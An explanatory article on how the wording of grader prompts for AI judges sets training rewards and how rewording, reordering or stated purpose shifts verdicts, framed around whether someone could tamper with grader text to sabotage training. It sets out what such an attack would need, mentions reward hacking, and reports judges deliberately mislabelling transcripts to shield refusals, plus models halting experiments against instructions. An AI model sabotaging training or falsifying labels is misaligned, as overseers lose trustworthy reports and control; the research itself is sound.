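# Tampering with grader prompts: how the wording given to an AI judge can change what a model is trained to do

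## What is a grader prompt, and how does it become a reward?

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further by grading its answers and making answers like the higher-graded ones more likely. People did this grading at first, but a second language model, the judge, now does much of it, either scoring one answer or choosing between two. The grader prompt is all the text the judge receives apart from the material it grades: the instructions, the criteria, any worked examples and the format for the reply. The judge returns a verdict, which is a score, a label or a choice. Software converts verdicts into training signals for the model being trained, which is called the policy.

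A grader prompt is ordinary prose in a file. An employee, intruder or AI agent who can edit that file might therefore change what the policy learns without directly changing the policy, its training questions or the training code.

### Why developers use judges

A program can grade some answers without a judge, for example by comparing the final line of a maths solution with the known result or by running a test suite on a piece of code. Such checks suit reinforcement learning, in which the policy samples an answer, the answer receives a reward, and the training procedure makes well-rewarded answers more probable. One sampled answer together with its reward is an episode. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model on mathematics, code and logic with rule-based rewards alone. The company avoided neural reward models for those tasks because it had found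 such models prone to reward hacking, in which a policy learns to raise its reward without doing the intended task better.

No program can check medical advice or a summary of a research field in this way. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) point out that correctness, completeness, relevance and safety all matter at once. People can weigh these qualities, but slowly, and a developer who changes the objective has to collect their labels again. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic gave that delay as one reason for having a model do part of the grading.

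The judge that sets the reward is often not the best one available, because the choice depends on price. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained against OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini because it was cheap enough to grade every answer at every step. A stronger judge cost twenty times as much per token, so they used it only for periodic checks.

### What the text contains

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, published nearly all of their grader prompt, which is ordinary and several hundred words long. The opening line gives the judge the role of expert evaluator. The judge is then instructed to take each criterion separately, explain its decision and return true or false. The prompt also includes rules for awkward cases. A criterion with several parts is met only if the answer meets all of them, but if the criterion introduces a list with "such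 as", one item from the list is enough. Whether an answer that recommends only LED bulbs passes a criterion about saving electricity therefore depends on these two rules and on how the list is phrased. The prompt ends with a few worked examples and an output format that software can parse.

Other prompts leave more decisions to the judge. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) includes a prompt for a judge named DeepSeek-GRM. The prompt sets a scale from 1 to 10 and describes what scores of 1, 6 and 10 mean. The judge proposes further criteria and their weights for each query before it scores.

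The rubric, a term from school and university marking, is the part of a grader prompt that lists the criteria, with their weights or score levels if it has them. In training, each question commonly has its own rubric. Experts can write rubrics, but this takes a lot of work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), cites HealthBench, a medical benchmark for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations. So developers often have a language model write the rubrics instead. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI models a reference answer to each question and had them produce 7 to 20 criteria, each with a label such as "Essential" or "Optional".

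Someone could therefore edit any of several texts. A change to the general instructions affects every episode, while a change to a single rubric affects only the answers to its question. If the rubrics are machine-written, someone could also edit the prompt that produced them. The judge never sees that prompt, but it shapes the criteria for the whole training set.

Judges also differ in whether they score one answer at a time or choose the better of two. A score rates an answer on its own, while a choice shows only which answer the judge preferred, so a bad answer can still win if the other is worse. A judge choosing between two answers may also prefer whichever it sees first, so developers who use pairs usually show them in both orders or shuffle them. Training uses scores and choices in different ways.

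### From a choice to a trained model

Suppose the judge reads two answers to one question and picks the second. The record of that choice is a preference label. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised a method that trains the policy on such labels directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) compares the policy with a frozen copy of its starting point, and adjusts it until it has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. The quantity that training makes as small as possible is

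$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l)\big)\big], \qquad g = \log \frac{p}{p_0}$$

Here $p$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities that the policy and the frozen copy assign to an answer. Their log ratio $g$ measures how far training has raised or lowered that answer's probability, with $g_w$ for the preferred answer and $g_l$ for the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, the constant $\beta$ controls how far the policy can move from its starting point, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all labelled pairs. Each update pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, most strongly for pairs that the policy currently has in the wrong order.

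The formula does not include the judge's reasons for its choice. If a different grader prompt had led the judge to pick the other answer, $g_w$ and $g_l$ would swap, and the same rule would push the model in the opposite direction.

Many developers use the preference labels to train a reward model, a network that predicts which answers the judge would favour, and then use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. In that case, the grader prompt affects the reward indirectly, through the labels.

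### From a score to a trained model

In rubric-based reinforcement learning the reward is the judge's score of the answer against a rubric. The usual score is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. In the notation of Gunjal and colleagues,

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge counts it as met and 0 if not.

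A rubric for a question about combining two medicines might give a weight of 5 to naming the interaction correctly, 3 to suggesting a safer alternative, and 2 to advising the user to ask a pharmacist. An answer that meets the first and third criteria earns 5 + 2 out of 10, so its reward is 0.7. If the judge reads the instructions slightly differently and decides that the advice about the pharmacist is too vague to count, the same answer gets a reward of 0.5.

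What 0.5 does to the policy depends on the other answers to the same question. The common training method here is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy answers one question several times, often sixteen. Each answer then receives an advantage, a measure of how much better or worse it did than its siblings:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

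Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation, the typical distance of the rewards from their mean. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Every token (word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage, so a verdict about one sentence on pharmacists affects the training signal for the entire answer.

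Suppose the example answer has three siblings with rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. If the answer's reward is 0.7, it is above the group's mean of 0.625, and its advantage is about +0.58. If its reward is 0.5, the mean drops to 0.575 and its advantage is about −0.58. Changing one verdict on the least important criterion therefore makes training discourage the answer instead of encouraging it.

The same subtraction also protects the policy from some errors. If a judge lowers every score in a group by the same amount, the mean falls by that amount too and the advantages stay the same. An edit to the grader prompt therefore matters only if it changes some scores in a group more than others. When the scores are almost equal, though, the division enlarges the remaining differences. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this effect among the method's biases. If sixteen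 answers all earn 0.7, the policy learns nothing from that question, but if a changed verdict drops one of them to 0.5, that answer's advantage is −3.9.

Some judges give one overall mark instead of scoring each criterion separately andAdding the scores with a fixed formula. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two methods. For the overall mark, the judge received the whole rubric, including the importance labels, and rated the answer from 1 to 10. This method gave stronger results, but it is harder to audit because there is no record of which criterion lowered the mark.

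### From Constitutional AI to rubric rewards

Bai and colleagues established the method in 2022. They gave an AI judge a conversation, two possible replies and one short principle, such as to pick the reply that a wise and ethical person would more likely give. They wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. The judge produced 182,831 preference labels on harmlessness, which they mixed with human labels on helpfulness to train a reward model. For most labels, they used the probability that the judge assigned to each reply rather than only its choice, so a principle that lowered the judge's confidence in a reply from 60% to 55% would change the training data even though the same reply won.

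Models trained for too long became preachy and added stock phrases of comfort to their refusals, so the researchers reworded some principles to discourage accusatory replies. They thought this improved the models' behaviour but did not measure it. In a footnote, they write that the principles deserve careful study because they contain so few bits of information.

DeepSeek has documented two later uses. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes having the model judge answers to open-ended questions, with several votes per verdict, and using the verdicts as feedback for its own training. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled. The researchers averaged the verdicts, discarded the close calls and trained a reward model on the remaining 66,000 pairs. This filter should reduce the effect of small changes in the judge's bias, although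 a changed prompt would also change which pairs are kept. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

In 2025 researchers began using the rubric score itself as the reward. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge. They compared two grader prompts, keeping the starting model and judge the same. When the prompt included a rubric for each question, the trained policy's HealthBench score was up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than when the judge simply rated answers from 1 to 10. *DR Tulu* (2025) extended the idea to models that search the web and write long reports. Its judge scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and its rubrics change during training. By August 2026 Yang and colleagues were calling rubric-based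 reinforcement learning "a standard way" to train models on tasks without checkable answers. They and Mahmoud's group describe training policies of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, which are much smaller than frontier models.

*DR Tulu* argues that a rubric's concrete criteria leave less room for a judge's own biases and make scores steadier from run to run. In support, Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics brought judges of every size closer to human preferences. But a judge that follows its criteria faithfully will also follow altered criteria, and because rubrics leave less to the judge's discretion, the scores depend more on how the rubric is worded.

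### The worry, and what an attack would need

A few hundred words of plain text can set the reward for a very large number of episodes. Each medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues had about 1.0 million episodes (12,519 questions, 16 answers to each and five passes through the data), all marked under one set of instructions. As an indication of scale at a leading developer, DeepSeek's rule-based run on reasoning tasks had some 5.3 million. Grader instructions also change often. Chen and colleagues catalogue methods that revise rubrics, some of them at every training step, so an extra edit may not stand out. Many criteria are also shared between questions, and Yang and colleagues warn that once a policy finds an easy way to satisfy a shared criterion, training reinforces the shortcut on every question at once.

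None of this makes an attack feasible. A harmful edit would have to get past each of these questions, and a failure at any one of them would stop it:

1. Do verdicts change when someone rewords or reorders a grader prompt and leaves its meaning alone?
2. Do they change further, and in a consistent direction, when the prompt states different criteria or a different purpose?
3. Can the edited prompt still pass validation, the comparison with trusted labels that a developer runs before using it?
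4. Does the shift in verdicts reach the policy, or does it wash out during training?
5. Can a faulty reward go unnoticed for long enough inside a working AI company?
6. Does anyone with access to the text have a reason to prefer this route to easier kinds of sabotage?
7. Would the edit escape the checks that a careful developer could put in place?

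## How much do verdicts change when a prompt is reworded or reordered?

In experiments, some verdicts change when a grader prompt is reworded without changing its meaning, although none should. It is hard to tell how many changed because of the new wording, since a judge can also give different verdicts on the identical prompt.

A judge can change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same. Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words, reduces this variation when set to zero. The model should then always pick the most probable word, but small computing differences between runs still cause some variation. Repeat agreement is how often a judge gives the same verdict when it receives the identical prompt twice. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, measured it at temperature zero for seven judges on five test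 sets and got values from 0.64 to 0.98. If 20% of verdicts differ after a rewording, that is a large effect for a judge with a repeat agreement of 0.98, but no evidence of an effect for a judge at 0.80, because 20% of its verdicts would differ without the rewording.

### JudgeSense

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) sent 880 items to 25 judges, with two wordings of the prompt for each item, and corrected the results for this noise. The items come from four collections with human labels. In 250 of them, the judge answers yes or no to whether a statement is factually correct. In another 250, it rates the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. In a further 250, it picks which of two passages is more relevant to a query about COVID-19, and in the remaining 130 it picks the better of two chatbot answers.

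The researchers wrote five instructions for each task and assigned two of them to each item. One factuality instruction asks whether the statement is "factually correct" and another whether it is "accurate". Both demand a yes or a no, and the statement stays the same to the letter. The judge also receives an unchanged prompt a second time, which gives its repeat agreement. The cost of rewording is then

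$$\text{loss} = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reworded}}$$

where $A_{\text{repeat}}$ is repeat agreement and $A_{\text{reworded}}$ is the share of items that got the same verdict under both wordings. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B, for example, repeated all its coherence ratings on the identical prompt but only 66.8% of them on the reworded one, a loss of 0.332. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the same rating under both wordings 84.0% of the time. Its repeat agreement was only 90.2%, so the loss is 0.062, and more than half of the disagreement would have appeared without any rewording.

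The subtraction has a weakness of its own. Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the probabilities that a judge returns verdict $k$ on some item under the first and second wording. Two runs of the first wording agree with probability $\sum p_k^2$, two runs of the second with probability $\sum q_k^2$, and one run of each with probability $\sum p_k q_k$. If repeat agreement is the average over the two wordings, the expected loss on that item is

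$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

Because the loss squares each shift in the judge's rate of saying yes, moderate shifts in a noisy judge add little to it. Suppose a judge says yes 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under the other. The rewording has moved a fifth of its verdicts, but the loss is only 0.04. A judge without noise that changed its verdict on a fifth of the items would have a loss of 0.20. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from any combination of judge and task with a repeat agreement below 0.90, which excludes 11 of the 98 combinations.

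They also showed the effect directly with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. When they ran it inside an agent program that sends items in batches of fifty and does not let the user set the temperature, its repeat agreement on coherence fell from 0.998 to 0.684. Agreement across wordings fell less, from 0.792 to 0.560, so the gap between the two measures shrank from 0.206 to 0.124. A developer who used that gap to measure wording sensitivity would have found the judge less sensitive in this setting, even though it was less reliable.

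Averaged over the judges that pass the 0.90 bar, the loss from rewording was 0.181 on coherence, 0.057 on factuality, 0.045 on preference and 0.034 on relevance. A loss of 0.057 means that about six more verdicts in a hundred differ after a rewording than after a plain repeat. The researchers treat anything below 0.02 as too small to matter, though they chose that threshold after seeing the first judge's results. All four averages exceed it, but the 25 judges come from only eight companies, and seven of the judges are Alibaba's Qwen models. Models from one company share training data and methods, so they probably share weaknesses, and counting each as separate evidence overstates the strength of the results. When the researchers grouped judges by company, only coherence and factuality were still reliably above 0.02. Preference fell just short of that standard, and relevance fell further short.

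The averages hide large differences between judges. The table shows the loss for eight of them, roughly from oldest to newest.

| Judge | Coherence | Factuality | Preference | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.332 | 0.114 | 0.058 | 0.072 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.128 | 0.092 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.330 | 0.102 | 0.131 | 0.070 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.298 | 0.100 | 0.027 | 0.058 |
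| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.206 | 0.044 | 0.081 | 0.058 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 0.148 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.062 | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.012 |

The newest models in the table do best on most tasks, and Google's Flash model improved a great deal between versions 2.5 and 3.7. But Llama 4 Scout did about as badly as the older Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3.7 Flash lost slightly more on coherence than Qwen2.5 72B. Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusion about newer models, because the newer and older models also differ in developer, size and training. Size alone did not help much among three Qwen3 models, which lost 0.060 (8 billion parameters), 0.042 (14 billion) and 0.044 (32 billion) on factuality.

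These results replace an earlier version of JudgeSense, which the researchers withdrew after review. Its 75 items were hard-coded in the program, although the paper described them as taken from existing benchmarks. The correct answer came first in every comparison, so a judge that always picked the first answer looked both accurate and perfectly stable. One factuality instruction reversed the meaning of yes and no by asking whether the text contained errors, so a judge that answered both wordings correctly counted as inconsistent. The earlier version also concluded that the task matters more than the choice of judge, but that finding was based on three Anthropic models and did not hold for the larger set of judges.

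The reversed question shows how easily a flaw in a test can be mistaken for a flaw in the judges. In the new version, a program checks that both instructions in a pair call for the same answers in the same direction. But no independent rater has checked whether the two instructions in each of the forty pairs call for the same judgement, so some of the measured loss could come from small differences in meaning.

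### Tests with OpenAI judges and more wordings

JudgeSense includes no OpenAI models, although both Gunjal's and Yang's groups used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to set rewards in their training runs. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested GPT-4o-mini and the similar GPT-4.1-mini. In the main experiment, each judge compared the same two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the choices went against the majority for that question.

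To test wording, Yagubyan ran two judges on ten questions, 20 times under each of two prompts. The majority choice changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question (25%). With so few combinations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 49%, and the combinations are not fully independent because both judges saw the same questions.

The figure probably overstates the effect of wording. The second prompt also gave the judge step-by-step instructions, which can change how a model reasons. The answers were deliberately close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so small influences could decide many of the choices. The study also had no control comparing two batches of 20 runs with the same prompt, so some of the five changes could be due to chance. For the less stable half of the 29 questions, it took 15 runs for a majority vote to match the result of all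 50 runs 90% of the time.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, did include such a control, and they used five wordings of each prompt instead of two. They tested GPT-4o and four open models at a temperature close to zero. They measured agreement mainly with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Five runs of an identical prompt scored 0.89. Across the five wordings, the average score ranged from 0.26 for questions about the overall quality of a dialogue to 0.69 for questions about whether the evidence supports an answer. Ten freelance annotators given the same reworded instructions scored 0.80, so the wordings seem to have meant much the same to people.

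These drops look far larger than the losses in JudgeSense, but the two scales are not comparable. When nearly all items deserve the same verdict, chance agreement is high, so kappa can be low even if most verdicts match. The control was also small, with 100 samples per model.

To test whether the wording affects which model looks best, Subasic and colleagues then had one judge grade four models' answers under each of the five prompts. On factual questions from SQuAD v2, 43.3% of the models' rank positions changed between prompts, while none changed on one set of everyday dialogues. The SQuAD result is surprising because judges were otherwise steadier on factual questions than on matters of taste, but the models' scores on SQuAD may have been close together.

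### Reordering and renumbering the rubric

Scores can also change when a rubric's levels are reordered or relabeled, even if their descriptions stay the same. Most rubrics with a scale describe the levels in order from 1 to 5. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) listed them from 5 to 1, and in other runs replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals. They measured the flip rate, the share of answers whose score differed from the score under the usual prompt. For five judges on four datasets, reversing the list changed 20% to 46% of scores, letter grades changed 18% to 37%, and Roman numerals changed 16% to 52%. GPT-4o was among the steadiest judges, and the small Qwen3-8B was usually the least steady.

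Most of these changes are small. Reversing the list changed 23.6% of GPT-4o's scores on one dataset, by an average of about 1.2 points each, or 0.29 points averaged over all answers. The correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human ratings on that dataset rose only slightly, from 0.567 to 0.584. However, Li and colleagues did not run the unchanged prompt twice, so part of every flip rate they report is ordinary noise. That part could be large if repeated runs agree only as often as Kim and colleagues found.

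Kim and colleagues subtracted that noise in a harder test. They reversed the scale so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, as in German school marks, and then converted the scores back to the usual scale. A judge that follows the score descriptions should give every answer the same grade as before. In 30 of 35 combinations of judge and test set, agreement was more than 0.02 below repeat agreement.

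On summaries, GPT-4o-mini matched its own scores 90.1% of the time when the prompt was repeated unchanged and 65.2% after the scale was reversed, a loss of 24.9 percentage points. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 lost only 4.2 points on the same data. After the reversal, Google's Gemma 4 31B matched its earlier scores about as often as GPT-5.4 did, 80.8% against 81.9%. But Gemma repeated its scores almost perfectly on the unchanged prompt, so its loss was 16.9 points, four times that of GPT-5.4. Without correcting for how often each judge repeats its own scores, the two would look about equally stable. Because a reversed scale goes against a convention that is common in the judge's training data, the result is best read as a sign of how much the judge relies on the number itself. An ordinary rewording would probably change scores less.

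A level's position in the list also affects how often a judge picks it, and the same reordering can shift different judges' choices in opposite directions. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had judges score each answer under ten orders of the same five levels, with every level appearing equally often in every position. A judge that ignored position would pick each one 20% of the time. When scoring summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference.

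Many prompts ask for scores on several criteria at once, and the order of the criteria can also affect the scores. Xu and colleagues moved each criterion through every position and compared its average scores. Position had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The gap between a criterion's highest- and lowest-scoring positions averaged between 0.21 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest gap was 0.80.

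Among four candidate answers, the one that scored highest under the standard order of score levels differed from the one with the highest average score over ten orders on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may be broken ties, because answers can easily share a whole-number score under one order but rarely have the same average over ten.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), from Peking University and Tencent, reports a related effect with criteria like those in rubric-based training. The researchers had judges mark each criterion in a separate call, then mark the whole list in one call. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways for 88.7% of the criteria, but because the rubrics are long, only 36% of the conversations kept all their verdicts. Shuffling the list had a similar effect. When the criteria were shuffled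 on a set of scientific questions with up to eight criteria each, Qwen3-14B kept every score for only 26% of the answers. Agreement between repeated runs was at least 0.98 for all the judges, so noise does not explain these changes.

### Are ratings less stable than choices?

In JudgeSense, the five-point coherence ratings lost about three times as much agreement as any other task. This may be because a five-point scale has more boundaries to cross. A slight change to the prompt can move a borderline rating from 3 to 4, while a yes-or-no judge may become less confident and still give the same verdict. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested this explanation by merging the ratings into two classes, 4 or 5 and 3 or below. The loss on coherence fell from 0.181 to 0.074, so the number of levels accounts for about 59% of it. The remaining loss is still somewhat larger than the 0.057 for factuality.

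The other studies suggest that what a judge is asked matters at least as much as the answer format. Subasic and colleagues found more raw agreement on yes-or-no tasks than on ratings (0.32 against 0.14), but less after correction for chance (0.21 against 0.28). Their judges were more consistent when rating from 1 to 5 whether evidence supported an answer than when deciding, yes or no, whether a reply was interesting. Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern within one format. For six of seven judges, reversing the scale did the least harm to ratings of whether a summary agrees with its source, which a judge can check line by line, and more harm to ratings of coherence and relevance, which call for an overall impression.

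Using fewer levels does not remove judges' preference for certain positions either. For five of the six judges that Xu and colleagues tested, this preference was weakest with three or five levels and stronger with two or nine. Choices between two answers have a different weakness, because the judge must usually name a winner even when the answers are equally good, as in many of Yagubyan's comparisons. None of these studies reworded both a rating prompt and a choice prompt for the same answers, so although ratings were less stable in JudgeSense's raw verdicts, it is unsettled whether they are less stable in general.

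Much rubric-based training uses one true-or-false verdict per criterion, and the closest match in JudgeSense is the factuality task, which had a loss of 0.057. Even a loss this small can affect many rewards, because each reward adds up many verdicts. If a rewording had an independent 5.7% chance of changing each verdict on a ten-criterion rubric, at least one verdict would change for about 44% of answers.

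### What a flip rate can show

A flip rate puts a limit on what one particular rewording can do. Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs, each with a long and a short answer, and a new wording changes 60 of its choices. If all 60 move towards the longer answer, that answer's share of wins rises by six percentage points. If 30 move each way, the share does not change at all. With $u$ for the share of choices that move towards the longer answer and $d$ for the share that move away from it,

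$$\text{flip rate} = u + d, \qquad \text{net shift} = u - d$$

The net shift can't exceed the flip rate, but the flip rate doesn't show whether there is a net shift or in which direction. JudgeSense counts both cases in the example as the same loss. Similarly, the mean rating can't shift by more than the average size of the changes. When Li and colleagues reversed the list of levels, GPT-4o's scores moved by 0.29 points on average, so the mean score could have risen or fallen by at most 0.29 points.

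The limit comes from the raw flip rate, before subtracting repeat noise. In the earlier example, where a judge says yes 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another, the loss is 0.04, but the share of yes verdicts moves by 20 percentage points. The limit also applies only to the wording and items tested. A different rewording can change different verdicts, so the flip rate of any one version does not limit what an editor can do by trying many.

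The verdicts that change are mostly close calls. In Yagubyan's repeated runs, 2.9% of choices went against the majority on 14 of the 29 questions, compared with an average of 23.6% on the other 15. A rewording is unlikely to make a judge choose a plainly bad answer. But close calls are probably common in training, because the answers in a group come from the same policy and often resemble each other.

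The tests of criterion order by Xu and colleagues do show which way scores move. Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, scored stories 0.52 points above its average for engagement when that criterion came first and 0.25 points below when it came fourth. Even a consistent shift like this may have little effect on training, because group relative policy optimisation cancels any change in score that all the answers in a group share.

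## How much do verdicts change when the prompt states different criteria or a different purpose?

Changing the criteria in a grader prompt can change far more verdicts than rewording it, and nearly all the changes can go in the same direction. Developers mostly want this, since a judge that gave the same verdicts under a strict rubric and a lenient one would be of little use. But a sentence about what will happen to the verdicts doesn't change the criteria, so it shouldn't change any verdicts. In one experiment, such a sentence changed more than half of some judges' verdicts.

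### Strict and lenient versions of one policy

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested the same judges with both rewordings of a safety policy and changes to its meaning. Each judge read the policy and a record of what an AI agent had done, then returned "safe" or "unsafe". The policy listed six kinds of violation, such as helping with fraud or sharing a user's data without authorisation. The researchers wrote a strict and a lenient version covering the same six. The strict version is absolute and tells the judge to choose "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient version tells the judge to look for clear and significant harm and to lean towards "safe".

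Switching the prompt from strict to lenient changed 32.0% of verdicts on 200 records for Claude Haiku 4.5, 35.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, 59.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, 61.5% for GPT-5.4-mini and 70.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Of the 516 changes, 515 went from unsafe to safe. Rewrites that three annotators had unanimously certified as equivalent had a much smaller effect. Averaged over three kinds of rewrite, the share of verdicts that changed was at most 7.6 percentage points higher than when the same prompt was repeated.

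The large figures are partly due to the choice of records. The benchmark has human labels under a strict and a lenient standard, and the researchers called a record ambiguous if its two labels differed. About a tenth of the benchmark is ambiguous, but they raised the share to half in the pool from which they drew the 200 records. If the sample kept that mix, a judge that matched the human labels exactly would change about half its verdicts. By that measure, DeepSeek-V3.2 changed too many verdicts under the new policy and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed too few. All five judges would probably change fewer verdicts on an ordinary mix of records.

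The rule for doubtful cases and the higher threshold for harm probably caused most of the effect, though Weng and colleagues did not test them separately. Softening the verbs does not explain it. When they changed only the strength of the obligations, from a prohibition to advice, the excess over repeat noise was between −2.5 and 6.1 points.

Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, examined the parts of a strict grading instruction. They had language models grade a computer vision exam taken by 570 students and marked independently by two people, whose scores differed by 2.61 points out of 35 on average. With a neutral prompt, all 17 open models came within 7.5 points of the human average. The researchers then added a short preamble that gave the grader a harsh role, asked for the lowest defensible score on flawed work, and ruled out partial credit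 for code that does not run. The average error rose to 8 points or more for 14 of the 17 models, and three of them gave almost every student zero.

The harsh role explained little of this. On its own it moved each of three models by less than two points, while a "fair" grader with the same two instructions about credit still gave zeros. The instruction against partial credit also contradicted the rest of the prompt, which set out partial credit item by item. In two runs that the researchers checked by hand, the written explanations listed partial credit for 20% and 43% of the submissions that scored zero. So some of these models followed one sentence and disregarded the rest. Stronger models balanced the conflicting instructions more. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17.

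Training can make a judge less responsive to such text. Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned five small open models on about 3,900 human-marked examples. The strict preamble and two similar ones then raised the average error by at most 0.32 points. The likely drawback is that an honest developer's edits to the prompt would also have less effect.

Changes to the instructions matter less where the right answer leaves little room for opinion. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten models 600 very hard questions, each with an answer to check and the correct answer beside it. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and more detailed instructions rarely changed their accuracy. But wrong answers that the judge accepted made up 81.3% of the errors with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long prompt containing rules and examples.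 At an error rate of 3.5%, that difference comes to about one verdict in a hundred. The accuracy figure is somewhat inflated, because for 553 of the 600 items the researchers took the judges' own near-unanimous verdict as the truth.

The choice of numbers on a scale can also affect a judge's ratings. The same researchers had judges rate the toxicity of sentences on several scales, then converted all the ratings to a range from 1 to 7. On a scale from −3 to 3, the judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because they took zero to mean "neutral" when it was only the midpoint. Longer prompts that spelled out the levels reduced the error. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found that judges' scores were consistent across scales for fairly objective tasks but much less consistent for the overall quality of a chatbot's answer or a summary.

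### A sentence about what the labels are for

In all these cases the new text bears on how good the answer is. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) instead changed something unrelated to the answer's quality. Their report on Anthropic's alignment research blog, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describes "motivated mislabelling", in which a judge, because of what a label will be used for, gives one it has reason to think is wrong. They first suspected this when a Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge mislabelled records of Claude models that had stopped or delayed experiments against explicit instructions.

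The controlled test used a fixed set of 18 transcripts. In each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 works for an operator, the person or company that deploys it, and refuses an instruction on ethical grounds. Ten refusals concern experiments meant to cause distress in AI systems, and eight concern systems for the surveillance of citizens. The judge had to decide whether the model followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label is "non-compliant" in all 18 cases, even when the refusal is admirable. The researchers labelled the transcripts by hand, and judge models from OpenAI and Google gave the same labels. The researchers concede that a few transcripts are open to argument, for instance where the model escalates a concern and then follows a later instruction.

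The prompt placed the judge in the training pipeline of its own developer. One sentence varied:

- In the standard condition, transcripts labelled non-compliant would become negative examples, so that future models would learn not to refuse like this.
- In the reversed condition, transcripts labelled compliant would become the negative examples.
- In the third condition the researchers removed the sentence but still described the judge as a classifier in the pipeline.

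Each judge made 90 calls per condition, an average of five per transcript. In the standard condition, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. Its error rate was 27.8% with the sentence removed and 16.7% with the consequence reversed. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% in the standard condition to 3.3% in the reversed one. The table also includes a later test in which the researchers deleted the mention of the pipeline as well.

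| Judge | Standard sentence | Sentence removed | Pipeline not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 27.8% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 18.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 25.6% | 8.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 22.2% | 18.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 38.9% | 51.1% |

That one sentence raised the share of wrong labels by 40 to 58 percentage points. The errors that remain without it seem to have another cause. In the cases the researchers inspected, the judges had found a loophole in the question, for example by counting a refusal as obedience to some higher-level rule. Only Opus 4.7's verdicts changed significantly when the prompt no longer mentioned the pipeline, so most of these judges were probably not guessing how the labels would be used.

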